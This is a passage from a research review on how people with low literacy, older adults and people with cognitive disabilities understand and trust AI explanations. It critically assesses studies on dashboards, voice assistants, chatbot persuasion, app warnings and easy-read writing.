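Managers with medium or high AI literacy rated the dashboard significantly better with every type of explanation, but those with low AI literacy did not. Ratings in the low group rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in the other two groups. But the low group had only 91 managers, or about 30 for each type of explanation, so a real improvement of that size could easily go undetected. The result doesn't establish that people who know little about AI find explanations useless.

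The table below shows the results on tested understanding. Each cell gives the average number of statements, out of five, that managers judged correctly before and after the explanation was added. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

| AI literacy | Important features | "What if?" | Ranking criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.70 to 2.48 | 2.93 to 2.36* | 2.73 to 2.17* |
| Medium | 2.75 to 2.95 | 2.59 to 2.32 | 2.68 to 2.20* |
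| High | 1.98 to 3.35* | 2.29 to 2.55 | 2.48 to 2.04* |

Managers with low AI literacy did worse with all three explanations, and two of the declines were significant. The evidence for each individual decline is modest. With nine comparisons in the table, one could be significant by chance alone. Everyone also saw the plain dashboard first, so some of the managers may have been tired or bored by the second round. Still, nothing in the table suggests that any of the explanations helped this group.

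The one big improvement was among managers with high AI literacy who saw the important features, but part of it may be a return to a more normal score. That group began at 1.98, the lowest score in the table and only slightly above the 1.67 expected from guessing. The researchers call the result astonishing and suspect that something was unusual about the group.

The managers with high AI literacy also had the lowest scores on the plain dashboard in all three columns, so the explanations can't have caused that. The cause is more likely the way the researchers measured AI literacy, which was to ask people how much they agreed with statements such as that they could explain in general terms how machine learning works. This measures confidence as much as knowledge, and the researchers think many of the high scorers were overconfident. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that good readers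 can misunderstand an explanation, but much weaker evidence about how real knowledge of AI would affect their understanding.

*Contextualizing the "Why"* (2024), a smaller experiment, looked for a type of explanation that would suit beginners. It compared a new type, the visual map, with three common methods, using 49 online participants who had either high or low AI literacy. Those with low AI literacy preferred the map and found it the least mentally demanding, while those with high AI literacy had no strong preference. However, the experiment measured satisfaction, mental effort and overall opinion, not understanding. People can find a picture easy and still see information in it that isn't there, as happened with the bar charts in the study by Xuan and colleagues.

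Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, gave members of the public written questions about the rules that researchers use to check whether a model is fair. One of these rules, demographic parity, requires a model to select the same proportion of people from each group, such as men and women. People with more education understood the rules better, but the study tested understanding of abstract rules, not the reasons for one person's result. Some of the gap may also come from the test format, because a written quiz favours people who are used to taking written tests.

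Researchers have not yet compared people who know equally little about AI but differ in how well they read. Without that comparison, an organisation can't know whether its readers need simpler sentences, a short lesson on what AI does, or both.

### Pictures and speech instead of text

The jaundice study suggests that simply replacing text with pictures may not make AI explanations easier to understand. A drawing of a woman going to a clinic resembles what it stands for, which probably helps pregnant women understand the paper aids that health workers carry to show them when to seek urgent care. But the yellow patch in a LIME picture doesn't resemble its meaning, "this area counted towards the result". Viewers have to learn this convention, much as readers have to learn letters, so replacing text with such a picture gives them a new reading task that nobody has taught them.

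The best version of the jaundice picture relied on words. The workers who came closest to the right meaning had read the label beside the circles, but only after the researchers asked them to. This suggests that they could read a short sentence and that the bigger problem was getting them to look at it. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding short explanations written by a language model to explanation charts improved how well people felt they understood. Those participants were highly educated and used AI often, and felt understanding is a weak substitute for a test, but both results favour a simple picture with a sentence over a picture alone.

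Speech could deliver that sentence without anyone having to read it, and there is fairly good evidence that speech reaches people. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026), which reports lessons from several projects, calls telephone lines indispensable for reaching women and older farmers who lack the right phone or the skills to use it. In those projects, having to type or record a question put off many first-time users, and supporting minority languages was difficult. So speech helps with the first two steps from notice to remedy, receiving the information and hearing it, as long as the system speaks the person's language and starts the conversation.

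There is much less evidence on the third step, understanding. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that turns readings from farm sensors into WhatsApp messages. Users found it clearer than a dashboard of charts, whatever their level of literacy. But this was their own opinion, and the chatbot was interpreting measurements such as soil acidity, not explaining how an AI system had reached a decision. One farm manager said that people who hadn't studied would need the bot's recommendations. People can follow a recommendation without learning why the system made it, which is usually fine but doesn't help them when the recommendation is wrong.

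Speech also has drawbacks. A listener can't glance back at a number she missed, and "95% confident" is no clearer aloud than on a screen. Listeners can also give a voice more authority than its makers intended. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) showed 20 Indian health workers a chatbot for practising difficult conversations about family planning, and several proposed playing its audio to family members during real visits.

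A chatbot's style can also affect whether people question its advice. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, showed 61 health workers in Rajasthan the same advice from four mock chatbots. One gave it plainly, one cited what most health workers in the area did, one told stories about a fellow worker, and one used the formal tone of the health department. The workers preferred the storyteller by a wide margin, but they too readily followed its wrong advice. They liked the health department's version least, but it made them more inclined to stop and check. In this study, the workers' preferences alone would have been a poor guide to choosing a format.

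The most promising format may be a statement of the symptoms behind the diagnosis, which the workers in the jaundice study asked for. The app could play a spoken message in Hindi explaining that the baby may have moderate jaundice because the stomach and legs look yellow but the soles of the feet do not, and that the app can be wrong. The worker would not need to interpret colours, percentages or rows of photos, and she could check each symptom by looking at the baby. Okolo and colleagues did not try this. A fair test would include some wrong diagnoses and count how often the workers noticed them.

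## Do explanations help older adults?

Older adults often say they want explanations from AI systems, but studies so far have not shown that explanations help them understand a system or catch its mistakes. In most of these studies, researchers asked people what explanations they would like, usually from a voice assistant at home.

### What older people ask for

In *Sometimes You Need Facts, and Sometimes a Hug*, Mathur, Zubatiy and colleagues (2026) interviewed 23 people aged 65 to 78, made up of eleven couples and one woman whose partner had to withdraw. Twelve of the 23 had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking that is less severe than dementia.

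The researchers used storyboards about a home robot called Rosey. Each couple chose one routine scene and one emergency, and a researcher read out four possible explanations for each. When Rosey warned of smoke in the kitchen, the reasons were:

- the person had mentioned forgetting to turn off the stove last week;
- the smoke detector had just gone off and the kitchen was hotter than normal;
- the person had gone to the laundry room while food was cooking;
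- Rosey was about 95% confident that there was smoke.

Explanations based on past conversations received the largest share of the positive ratings for routine reminders, while explanations based on sensors did for emergencies. People liked some warmth in a reminder to stretch, but one man said he would be "pretty mad" if Rosey were too sweet when his kitchen might be on fire.

The bare percentages came last in both situations. One woman wanted to know what "92% confident" was based on. A few participants with technical careers or more familiarity with technology minded the numbers less, so the dislike may have as much to do with experience as with age.

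Participants also wanted to question the assistant. Many preferred a short reason first, with more detail if they asked, and some wanted to know what would happen if they waited. One man asked what Rosey would do if his watch misread his heart rate, as it often did when he sweated. An explanation that only repeated the watch's reading would sound just as convincing when the reading was wrong. His household suggested that Rosey could mention the watch's past problems and ask whether he felt all right, which would give him something to check.

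*What should AI explain to you?* (van Leersum, 2026) found less agreement in Dutch interviews with 28 people aged 66 to 86. All had heard of AI but struggled to define it, and only three knowingly used it. Their views on explanation fell into five groups. A few people wanted no explanation, because they thought AI would work best if humans left it alone. Others thought explanations would be too difficult for them. A third group wanted to know the reasons themselves, in varying detail. A fourth wanted someone else, such as a care professional, to understand the explanation and pass it on. The last group wanted to question the system and reach a decision jointly, for example by comparing the AI's diagnosis with the doctor's.

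For the fourth group, a supporter is the main reader, so a clearer letter or a slower voice would help only if a supporter is available. Explanations were also irrelevant for some people. One woman had agreed to motion sensors from her home-care provider without knowing how they worked. A few days later, one of her daughters texted to ask if she was all right, because the sensors had not detected her in the living room. She had gone out early to meet a friend. The reason for the alert was clear and accurate, but she had the sensors removed and now messages her daughters every morning.

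### An experiment with 140 people

In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) tested how the content and tone of an explanation affect older adults' opinions of it. They recruited 140 people, average age 66, through Prolific. Each person went through 16 storyboards in which a voice assistant called Robin gives a reminder or an emergency alert to Arthur, an older man living alone, and then explains why.

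Participants saw four routine scenes and four emergencies, each in two versions. Robin cited past conversations in one version and current conditions at home in the other. For a reminder to take out the rubbish, Robin might cite Arthur's stated preference for Thursday mornings or a sensor showing that the bin was full.

The researchers also randomly assigned each participant to one of four personalities for Robin, with 35 people in each group. The agreeable Robin suggested that a reminder might be helpful, while the disagreeable one told Arthur to take the rubbish out now. The extraverted Robin was enthusiastic, and the reserved one was terse. Within each version of a scene, all four gave the same facts in the same synthetic voice.

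After every four storyboards, participants rated Robin and the explanations on seven measures. The table shows the main results, with an asterisk for each statistically significant difference.

| Measure (scale) | Agreeable over disagreeable (rank correlation) | Home conditions over past conversations (points) | The same, in emergencies only (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 0.33* | +0.10* | +0.25* |
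| Reliance (1–5) | 0.31* | +0.17* | +0.36* |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1–5) | 0.30* | +0.18* | +0.39* |
| Intention to adopt (1–7) | 0.32* | +0.25* | +0.55* |
| Perceived intelligence (1–5) | 0.05 | +0.17* | +0.26* |
| Likeability (1–5) | 0.37* | +0.13 | +0.29* |
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 0.38* | −1.64 | No separate test |

The rank correlation of 0.33 for trust means that, counting ties as half, a randomly chosen person from the agreeable group would give a higher trust rating than one from the disagreeable group about two times in three. Much of this gap may come from dislike of the disagreeable Robin, which participants called rude and condescending. The experiment had no neutral Robin for comparison, so it can't show how much friendliness helped.

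The advantage of citing home conditions came from the emergency scenes, and even there the gain in trust was only a quarter of a point. In routine scenes, the two sources of evidence did not differ significantly on any of the six measures compared. The extraverted and reserved versions of Robin received similar ratings overall, but trust in the reserved one rose by 0.31 points when it cited home conditions, while trust in the extraverted one barely changed, possibly because a terse assistant needs better evidence to be convincing.

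All of these results are participants' perceptions. Nobody had a real stove to check, and the researchers measured "reliance" with questions about relying on Robin, so they could not observe what people would do. The sensor readings were also always correct. If people rely more on explanations that cite sensors, that is useful only while the sensors work, and a faulty sensor could put them in danger.

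### Trust is neither understanding nor protection

Georgia Tech (2026) claimed in a press release about the interviews with the 23 older adults that older people are unlikely to trust voice assistants that don't give clear explanations. Neither those interviews nor the experiment with Robin can show what happens to trust without an explanation, because participants heard one every time. Georgia Tech also wrote that older people dislike percentages while younger people like them, but the researchers interviewed no younger people.

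Even if explanations increase trust, people can trust an explanation they don't understand, as the health workers in the jaundice study did. The satisfaction scale in the experiment with Robin measured only how well people felt they understood. The agreeable Robin scored higher than the disagreeable one, though both gave exactly the same facts. A company that judged its explanations by such ratings could raise its scores just by changing the tone.

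Trust also protects people only when the system is right. If a faulty sensor leads Robin to report that the stove is off when it is on, Arthur will go and check only if he doesn't trust Robin. Some evidence suggests that older people are less easily misled. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that trust fell most under misleading explanations among people aged 65 and over, though that group was small.

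This matters especially for scams, because a scammer needs the victim's trust. *Understanding Older Adults' Perceptions of AI Use in Financial Decisions* (Allahvirdi, Zahabi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 39 people with an average age of 63, almost all of them women and most of them caring for a relative. Of these, 64% said they would be likely to trust AI to detect scams. But when asked whether an AI application could help protect people from scams, only 26% gave a definite yes, and 56% answered "maybe".

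The researchers conclude that respondents would be willing to use AI for financial decisions if someone clearly explained the benefits. But the survey did not test any explanations, so it does not show whether they would protect people from fraud. A direct test would give people a mix of genuine and fraudulent payment requests, along with an AI system's warnings, some of them wrong, and compare how many of each kind they paid with and without the system's reasons. One respondent feared that scammers might pose as the protection itself, and clear, polite reasons could make them more convincing.

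### When a chatbot argues back

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) did measure whether people changed their minds. Its participants, 74 people aged 65 to 83 and 56 students aged 19 to 28, considered two moral dilemmas in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. They judged whether it would be appropriate to divert the trolley with a switch, killing one person on another track, and whether it would be appropriate to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley.

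Each participant then watched a recording of ChatGPT writing an argument against their answer, read the argument aloud, and judged the dilemma again. These arguments resemble written rationales, but they were not explanations of how an AI system had reached an output.

On the switch dilemma, 39% of the older adults changed sides, compared with 23% of the younger ones. On the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 41% and 32%. The overall age difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The researchers also measured how far people moved along the six-point scale, and older adults moved significantly further than younger ones on the switch dilemma but not on the footbridge dilemma.

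On the footbridge dilemma, the older adults who changed sides had scored lower on nine of ten cognitive tests than those who didn't. With both age groups combined, each additional IQ point was associated with about 6% lower odds of changing sides. On the switch dilemma, the study detected no relationship between cognitive scores and changing sides. The older participants' average IQ was 116, against a norm of 100 for their age, so the study may understate the effect among older people in general.

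General trust in AI did not predict who changed sides on either dilemma. People who had found the decision difficult were more likely to change sides, as were those less confident in their first answer, though the result for confidence was clear only on the switch dilemma.

The dilemmas have no agreed answer and a sound argument is a good reason to reconsider, so changing sides was not necessarily a mistake. Tamura and colleagues also had no comparison group that heard the same arguments from a person, so the effect may have little to do with AI.

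### Is it age or inexperience?

Only 12% of the older adults in that study had ever used a large language model, compared with 84% of the younger ones. The older group may have changed their minds more because of their age, or because most of them were new to the technology and impressed by it.

Tamura and colleagues tried to statistically separate the effect of age from that of prior language model use. On the switch dilemma, age still predicted changing sides after they accounted for prior use, and prior use made no detectable difference. This is weak evidence that inexperience isn't the whole explanation, because only nine older adults had used a language model and only nine younger adults had not, so the analysis depended heavily on those 18 people. The question about prior use was also yes or no, which grouped someone who had tried ChatGPT once with someone who used it every day.

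If the gap between older and younger adults comes mainly from inexperience, some practice with chatbots and their mistakes could help, and the gap should shrink as today's users grow old. If the main cause is slower thinking, the gap will remain, and older adults will need more time and text that stays on the screen.

In the cognitive tests, the older adults knew about as many words as the students, with average vocabulary scores of 34 and 36. But they scored lower on a test of speed with symbols (67 against 104) and on remembering strings of digits (25 against 35). These scores suggest that replacing long words may help older people like these less than reducing the number of facts they have to hold in mind at once. However, nobody compared different explanations to test this.

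The groups also differed in education. All the younger participants were university students, while 26 of the 74 older adults had no education beyond high school. The interviews about Rosey can't show the effect of schooling either, because 19 of the 23 participants had degrees. Nine of the 28 people in the Dutch study had no qualification or a practice-based one, but van Leersum does not sort the five views by education. Participants in the experiment with Robin reported their age, gender and experience with voice assistants, but not their schooling. They were also comfortable enough online to take part in Prolific studies, and 84% had more than a little experience with voice assistants, so the results may not hold for people who avoid such technology.

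Poor hearing or eyesight could also explain some apparent failures to understand. In the experiment, the researchers slowed Robin's speech by 10% and displayed a transcript after each clip, but they did not ask about hearing loss. The adjustments were sensible because someone who mishears "the stove is on" as "the stove is off" will misunderstand the explanation even if they reason well.

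## What is known about people with cognitive disabilities or different thinking styles?

There is very little evidence on how well people with cognitive disabilities understand AI explanations. Tielman, Suárez-Figueroa and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for all*, drew up a research plan for the subject because they found so little work on it. They say this is partly because the engineers who build explanations are often unfamiliar with what people with cognitive disabilities need, while the researchers who work with these people typically don't know how AI systems work internally.

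Their plan has three questions. The first is how explainable a system should be, which depends mainly on the stakes. A system that recommends songs needs less explaining than one that recommends medical treatment. The second is what level of understanding a particular user can reach, and which type of explanation would help them reach it. The third is whether engineers can build a system that generates that explanation.

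Tielman and colleagues compare this to pole vaulting. The height of the bar is the understanding that the situation requires, the explanation is the pole, and the AI system makes the pole. They note that even the best pole may not get a particular vaulter over the bar. If the woman with the benefit letter can't compare two income figures however clearly the office presents them, a better letter won't protect her. She will need someone to make the comparison with her, or the office will have to check its own figures.

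The plan also includes carers among the people who may need an explanation, sometimes more than the user does. One of its two invented scenarios is about John, a 50-year-old man with an intellectual disability that mainly affects his short-term memory. He uses an app that advises him on healthy eating. The app writes separate explanations of its privacy settings for John, his family and his doctors, tells John when something is difficult to explain, and regularly reminds him what they all decided. In the other scenario, a museum guide speaks to Mary, a student with a reading disability, and warns her when its simplified wording may be slightly wrong.

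The scenarios suggest useful things to test, but nobody has shown that they would work. The museum guide would have to detect its own mistakes. John's app uses large coloured icons to show its level of certainty, but the health workers in the jaundice study repeatedly misread coloured marks. Tielman and colleagues also want the app to explain John's reasons to his family and theirs to him. This would help them talk, but it doesn't settle who decides if they disagree.

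### What an explanation asks of the reader

Tielman and colleagues list the abilities that a cognitive disability can affect, but they don't match conditions to abilities. The table matches them for the benefit letter, based on what each condition generally involves. These matches are reasonable expectations, not results from tests of AI explanations.

| Ability | What the letter requires | Conditions that often strain it |
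|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping the office's figure of £900 in mind while finding a payslip | Dementia, intellectual disability |
| Attention | Getting through the first page to the reasons on the second | ADHD, dementia |
| Language | Working out what "assessed earnings" means | Aphasia (difficulty with language after a stroke or other brain damage), intellectual disability, and dyslexia when the words are in writing |
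| Reasoning about what did not happen | Imagining what the payment would have been if the office had counted only £500 | Intellectual disability, dementia as it advances |

These difficulties call for different remedies. A person with dyslexia may have no trouble following a counterfactual when someone reads it aloud. A person with aphasia may be able to reason about the decision but lose track of a spoken sentence, so reading it aloud could make things worse. A person with early dementia may understand the letter but forget the reason for the decision by the time the appeal form arrives. The table omits autism because it doesn't reliably impair any one of the four abilities. Some autistic people have an intellectual disability or speak very little, and others read and reason very well.

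### Warnings that people obey without understanding

*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about cognitive impairment and current AI. It covers 45 people aged 60 or over with doctor-diagnosed cognitive impairment (22 mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe). The researchers interviewed 31 of them and spoke to carers about the other 14. All 45 had come across AI systems designed for health or social support, such as medical chatbots, health-management apps, memory-training programs and chat companions.

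These systems mostly offered disclosures and controls. They warned that they were recording, described their advice as general, or blocked an action until a relative approved it. The interviews are therefore better evidence about warnings than about explanations of why an AI system produced an output.

People often changed what they did in response to warnings they didn't fully understand. One woman with mild impairment saw a pop-up telling her to leave an issue to her family. "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway," she told the researchers. Stopping may have been the safest choice, but she had no way to judge, and a mistaken warning would have stopped her too. A man who learned that an app would record him didn't know what this meant and felt uneasy. Another man understood the notice well enough to withhold information, which might be a problem if he was describing his symptoms.

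People noticed when the systems' answers were uncertain. One man asked whether his dizziness was serious, and the app's answer was that there were many possible causes and he should contact a doctor. Meng and colleagues report that this made him trust the app more. A woman compared her diet app to an "uncertain master". These users seem to have noticed uncertainty better than the health workers in the jaundice study, perhaps because the apps expressed it in ordinary words instead of percentages. But the interviews don't show whether this made anyone more careful with doubtful advice. A third user was annoyed that the app kept sending him to a doctor when he wanted a general idea.

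Controls caused more resentment. When one man tried to change the time of a reminder, the app first required a second person's face scan. The man who had asked about his dizziness objected to consulting his family about things he could decide himself: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." One woman had come to see the accessibility features as the barrier, because tasks she could once do alone now took many steps and involved other people.

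Some apps asked questions instead of giving answers. When one man couldn't find his medicine, the app asked him to think about whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before, and he gradually remembered. This kind of prompting could suit an AI explanation, since it breaks the reasoning into small pieces. But it takes effort, and another man said the app kept asking questions when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it.

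### What changes as impairment becomes more severe

Almost everyone with mild impairment described conflicts like these, as did many people with moderate impairment, but such conflicts were nearly absent from the accounts of people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the controls suit people with severe impairment, though they may suit some. This group used the systems less and asked them for simpler things, so they had fewer occasions to be frustrated. They may also have grown used to the restrictions, or become less able to notice and object to them. One carer said of a woman, "She just does whatever she's told."

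A man with moderate impairment gave a different account. He said he would once have been quite angry at getting so little information, but he could feel his mind slowing down and "this kind of limited information is just right for me". He is only one person, but because he was speaking for himself, his account is better evidence of a real change in what someone wants than any carer's impression.

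The other big change was that carers took over the difficult work. One said, "We basically click for him, and he just follows." Another described choosing between options that the patient didn't understand and then telling him what to do. In some cases a doctor checked the app's suggestion before the patient could act on it. The patient received an instruction from a person he knew, but the carer didn't pass on the system's warnings and reasons.

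An app can therefore seem easier to use because somebody else is doing the thinking. Of the six steps from notice to remedy, the carer reads the information, understands it and judges whether it is wrong, while the patient at most carries out the decision. An explanation that only the patient can see is then of little use, but one written for the carer does not help a patient who lives alone. In these interviews, carers of people with more severe impairment often made decisions for them rather than helping them decide.

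The right explanation may also change over time. *Designing Accessible, Explainable AI (XAI) Experiences* (Wolf and Ringland, 2020) gives the example of a system that monitors an older person at home. The person may need simpler explanations as their cognitive abilities decline, while a carer may want more detail as they gain experience. Meng and colleagues heard of a similar case, in which a man's carer thought it was enough for the system to tell him what to do next. But a carer who says that someone wants no further explanation may be right, or may just have stopped offering one.

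### What carers cannot tell us

The study can't separate the effect of severity from the effect of who was speaking. All its evidence on severe impairment comes from carers, while most of its evidence on mild and moderate impairment comes from the people themselves. Carers tended to value the controls, which gave them oversight and eased their worries about risk. If carers had also spoken for people with mild impairment, many of that group's complaints might have disappeared too.

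Some carers were relatives who saw the person every day, and others were doctors who saw patients mainly in clinics. (Meng and colleagues report seven of each in one place, and six doctors and eight relatives in another.) They were careful to use carers' accounts only for behaviour that a carer could observe, and they removed or qualified claims about what the person felt. The study therefore has no direct evidence about whether people with severe impairment felt restricted. Carers can miss a lot, as they did with mental health problems in the study that Kooijmans cites.

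The researchers also compared different people at different levels of impairment and did not follow anyone as their condition progressed, so the study can't show that a person's objections fade.

The researchers also didn't test understanding. People's reports that a warning had confused them are fairly convincing, since few people have a reason to pretend to be confused. But we don't know how many others misread a warning and felt sure they had understood it. Limited schooling may also explain some of the confusion. Fourteen of the 31 people interviewed directly had gone no further than primary school, and the researchers describe three of them as semi-literate. The man who didn't know what the recording notice meant was one of these three, so his difficulty may have had more to do with reading or unfamiliar technology than with his impairment.

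### Intellectual disability, autism, ADHD, dyslexia and aphasia

Research on neurodivergent people and AI mostly looks at what they use it for. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) summarises several such studies. In one, Carik and colleagues analysed 61 Reddit groups and found 20 uses for language models, including managing emotions, communicating and getting work done. Users often complained that the models wrote for neurotypical people, who think and communicate as most people do. Some got round this by describing their condition and preferences in the model's standing instructions. Other researchers have built tools for particular groups, such as an assistant that helps people with dyslexia write emails.

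The complaint about neurotypical output probably applies to explanations too, since a chatbot that is hard to follow on other subjects will also be hard to follow when it explains itself. But people who post on Reddit and rewrite a model's instructions are confident with text and know something about how the model works, so they may have little in common with an autistic man who has an intellectual disability and gets a letter from the benefits office.

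People who build AI often don't know what these users need. In *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), several creators of human-like AI admitted how little they knew about neurodivergent users. One said, "I actually don't know enough, I guess, about autism". Another creator left humour out of a system because neurodivergent people might misinterpret it. A third assumed that a chatbot would suit neurodivergent users because it tolerated spelling mistakes and gave simple answers. These guesses could be right, but none of the creators who made them had studied what neurodivergent people need.

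Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, write that current explanation methods create barriers for neurodivergent people, but they cite two earlier works for this and did not investigate it themselves. They surveyed 400 people about transparency in generative AI and compared them by role, country income level and technical skill. Only 28% of ordinary users felt that current practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of people who build AI. The survey doesn't show whether neurodivergent users are worse off than other users.

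None of this work tested whether people with an intellectual disability, autism, ADHD, dyslexia or aphasia understood why an AI system had produced an output. Peixoto and colleagues found no such test in their review, though a few may exist elsewhere. The nearest evidence for intellectual disability is the reading experiment by Säuberli and colleagues, which used ordinary German texts. It gives good reason to expect that people with intellectual disabilities would have difficulty with AI explanations, but it can't show which type would be easiest to understand.

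### Does it matter whether people like to think hard?

Researchers have done more work on differences in thinking style among the general public. One popular measure is need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, tested whether this trait affects how people use AI explanations.

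Researchers recruited 288 people through Prolific and asked each to accept or reject eight loan applications, after practicing on eight others with feedback. Some participants had no help, and some saw an AI system's prediction along with its confidence and overall accuracy. The rest saw the same information plus one of four kinds of explanation: similar past applicants, a SHAP chart, an if-then rule, or counterfactuals. The researchers used a six-item questionnaire to divide participants into those who enjoyed hard thinking more and those who enjoyed it less.

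Among people who saw explanations, the two groups were about equally accurate and found the task about equally difficult. Both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second, and the AI system's prediction and confidence last. Cau and Spano had expected people who enjoy thinking less to skip the explanation and rely on the prediction, but the rankings those people gave did not show this.

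Participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than SHAP charts, but decisions made with counterfactuals were slightly more accurate than those made without AI. That gain narrowly missed the researchers' strict threshold for significance, so it may be due to chance. Still, it is another reason not to choose an explanation by asking people which one they find clearest.

Cau and Spano review earlier experiments on need for cognition, which had mixed results. In one on nutrition, people who enjoyed hard thinking generally did better, and the others found the task more demanding. In one on music, explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in the playlists they were creating, and made the others less confident. A follow-up by the same team found no such effect when the explanations were always on screen instead of appearing on request. Cau and Spano suspect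 that their own loan task, with eleven facts about each applicant and an unfamiliar subject, was hard enough to hide any difference. The trait may also matter less than researchers had hoped.

Enjoying hard thinking is different from being able to do it. A person with an intellectual disability may love puzzles. This experiment gives no reason to think that people with cognitive disabilities understand explanations as well as other people do. The participants all had good English and good approval ratings from earlier Prolific studies, and they had to pass five attention checks.

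### An explanation redesigned for neglected users

Hamid, Moussaoui and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive Design of AI's Explanations*, tested whether AI explanations designed for people who are usually neglected also help everyone else, much as kerbs lowered for wheelchair users help people with prams and suitcases. If they do, organisations would have a good reason to design for the people they usually neglect.

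The neglected users in this study were people who approach technology in certain ways. A team of AI developers imagined a user called Abi, who is wary of unfamiliar features, has less confidence with computers, and likes to gather a lot of information before acting. These traits are more common among women. The developers asked at each step of their own program whether Abi would know what to do, and made 13 changes to it.

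The program showed two AIs playing a larger version of noughts and crosses, with charts explaining how one of them rated each square. Two of the changes stood out in participants' comments. Pointing at a square on a chart now brought up the exact chances of winning, losing and drawing, and a new list showed the five squares the AI player had rated highest for its last move.

Hamid and colleagues recruited 69 people who had never taken an AI course, most of them students. Thirty-four used the original program and 35 used the new one. To measure understanding, the researchers scored participants' written comments for correct and incorrect ideas about how the AI player worked, and asked participants to predict its next move.

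The group with the new program scored higher for ideas, averaging 129 against 109. The gap was wider among people who mostly resembled Abi (141 against 113). But the evidence for the overall gain is weak. The researchers used a one-sided test, which assumes that the changes could only help, and the p-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05. A two-sided test would have given about 0.10.

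People with the new program learned more about how the AI player chose its moves, but they predicted those moves no better, and possibly worse, than people with the original program. It was therefore risky to assume that the changes could only help. The new list showed the best squares for the previous move, and some people relied on it after the game had changed. On one turn, 20 of the 34 people with the original program predicted the right square, but only 8 of the 35 with the new one did.

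The researchers' scoring also favours people who write easily, because each correct idea earned points every time it appeared in a participant's comments. Someone with dyslexia could fully understand the AI player and still get a low score.

For people with cognitive disabilities, the changes themselves are the bigger problem. Abi wanted more information, so the developers added an extra list and percentages, which Inclusion Europe's easy-read rules tell writers to avoid. A change that helps one neglected group can shut out another, and the example of the lowered kerb doesn't reliably predict which will happen. Walking through a program as a particular person might still be useful if that person were John instead of Abi, especially if someone like John took part.

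### The case against tailoring

In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) doubt that individual differences matter much. They asked 149 people on Prolific to check the work of an AI system that flagged offensive internet comments. LIME highlighted the ten words that most influenced each decision, and a bar chart showed their weights. After 20 minutes, participants rated how well they understood the system and answered 12 questions about it, worth up to 15 points.

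Nimmo and colleagues compared these results with each person's age, gender, experience with AI and scores on five personality traits. Only age and openness to new ideas predicted tested understanding. Scores fell by about two points for every 30 years of age, and people who described themselves as more open also scored lower. The openness result is odd, and the researchers suspect that their short personality questionnaire measured the trait badly. Age and personality together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in scores. They conclude that lay users may be more alike than different, and that tailoring explanations to fine details of personality may be a waste of effort.

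That seems right for personality, because a benefits office would gain little by finding out whether a claimant is extraverted before writing to her. The study also found almost no correlation (0.01) between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they answered questions about it, which deserves more attention than it gets in the paper.

But the sample can't support the broader claim that users are much alike. The participants were all fluent in English, lived in mainly English-speaking countries, were 67 or younger, and could work through a fairly complicated screen of comments, charts and controls. The researchers did not measure reading ability, education, memory or any other cognitive ability. If everyone in a study reads well, reading ability can't explain differences in understanding, so it will seem not to matter. The German reading experiment, which did include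 people with intellectual disabilities, found a large gap between them and the comparison group.

Nimmo and colleagues recommend that designers concentrate on "more marked differences between larger user groups", such as data scientists, specialists and regulators. This is a milder position than their title, which asks whether personalization is a "rabbit hole", might suggest. Their advice applies at least as well to people who can't read the explanation, can't remember it, or rely on somebody else to tell them what it means.

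## Does plain language or easy read improve understanding?

Researchers have not shown that easy read reliably improves understanding for people with intellectual disabilities. There is better evidence that plain language helps general readers, mainly when writers change a text's structure and design as well as its words. Almost all of this evidence comes from health leaflets and other ordinary texts, so it applies only indirectly to AI explanations.

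### Where easy read came from

Easy read grew out of campaigning by people with intellectual disabilities. It gained prominence in the late twentieth century through self-advocacy groups, in which disabled people speak for themselves (Wilson, Irvine and colleagues, 2026, *Easy Read Health Information for People With Intellectual Disabilities*). These groups wanted readers to lead the writing. Public services around the world now use easy read, and companies sell it.

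Kooijmans puts plain language at B1, an intermediate level on the European scale of language ability, and easy read at A2 or A1, the two lowest levels. Easy-read guidelines generally share the basics of Inclusion Europe's rules, but there is no agreed list of what makes a text easy read. Wilson and colleagues counted 20 different guidance documents across the 29 studies they reviewed.

In two of those studies, existing easy-read health documents had an average reading age of 13 to 14, which means their words and sentences were about as long as a typical pupil of that age can manage. Research suggests aiming for a reading age of about eight. When a document labelled easy read fails to help, the cause may therefore be bad writing rather than the format.

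### A trial of simpler wording and a helper

The most informative experiment is *An open randomised controlled trial of the effects of linguistic simplification* (Buell and colleagues, 2020). It recruited 60 adults with intellectual disabilities, mostly through day services in the east of England. On average, the participants understood written text about as well as a typical seven-year-old and knew as many words as a nine-year-old. The researchers excluded 12 other people who could not read a beginner's text, so the trial provides no evidence about non-readers.

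Buell and colleagues wrote two versions of a leaflet about food and health, modelling the wording on the simplest and the most complex of about forty documents that England's health department had published as easy read. Both versions had about 280 words, large type and, as far as possible, the same pictures. On a readability formula, the simple version scored at the level of a child of eight or nine and the complex version at university level. The trial therefore compared easy and hard wording within an easy-read layout, rather than easy read with an ordinary leaflet.

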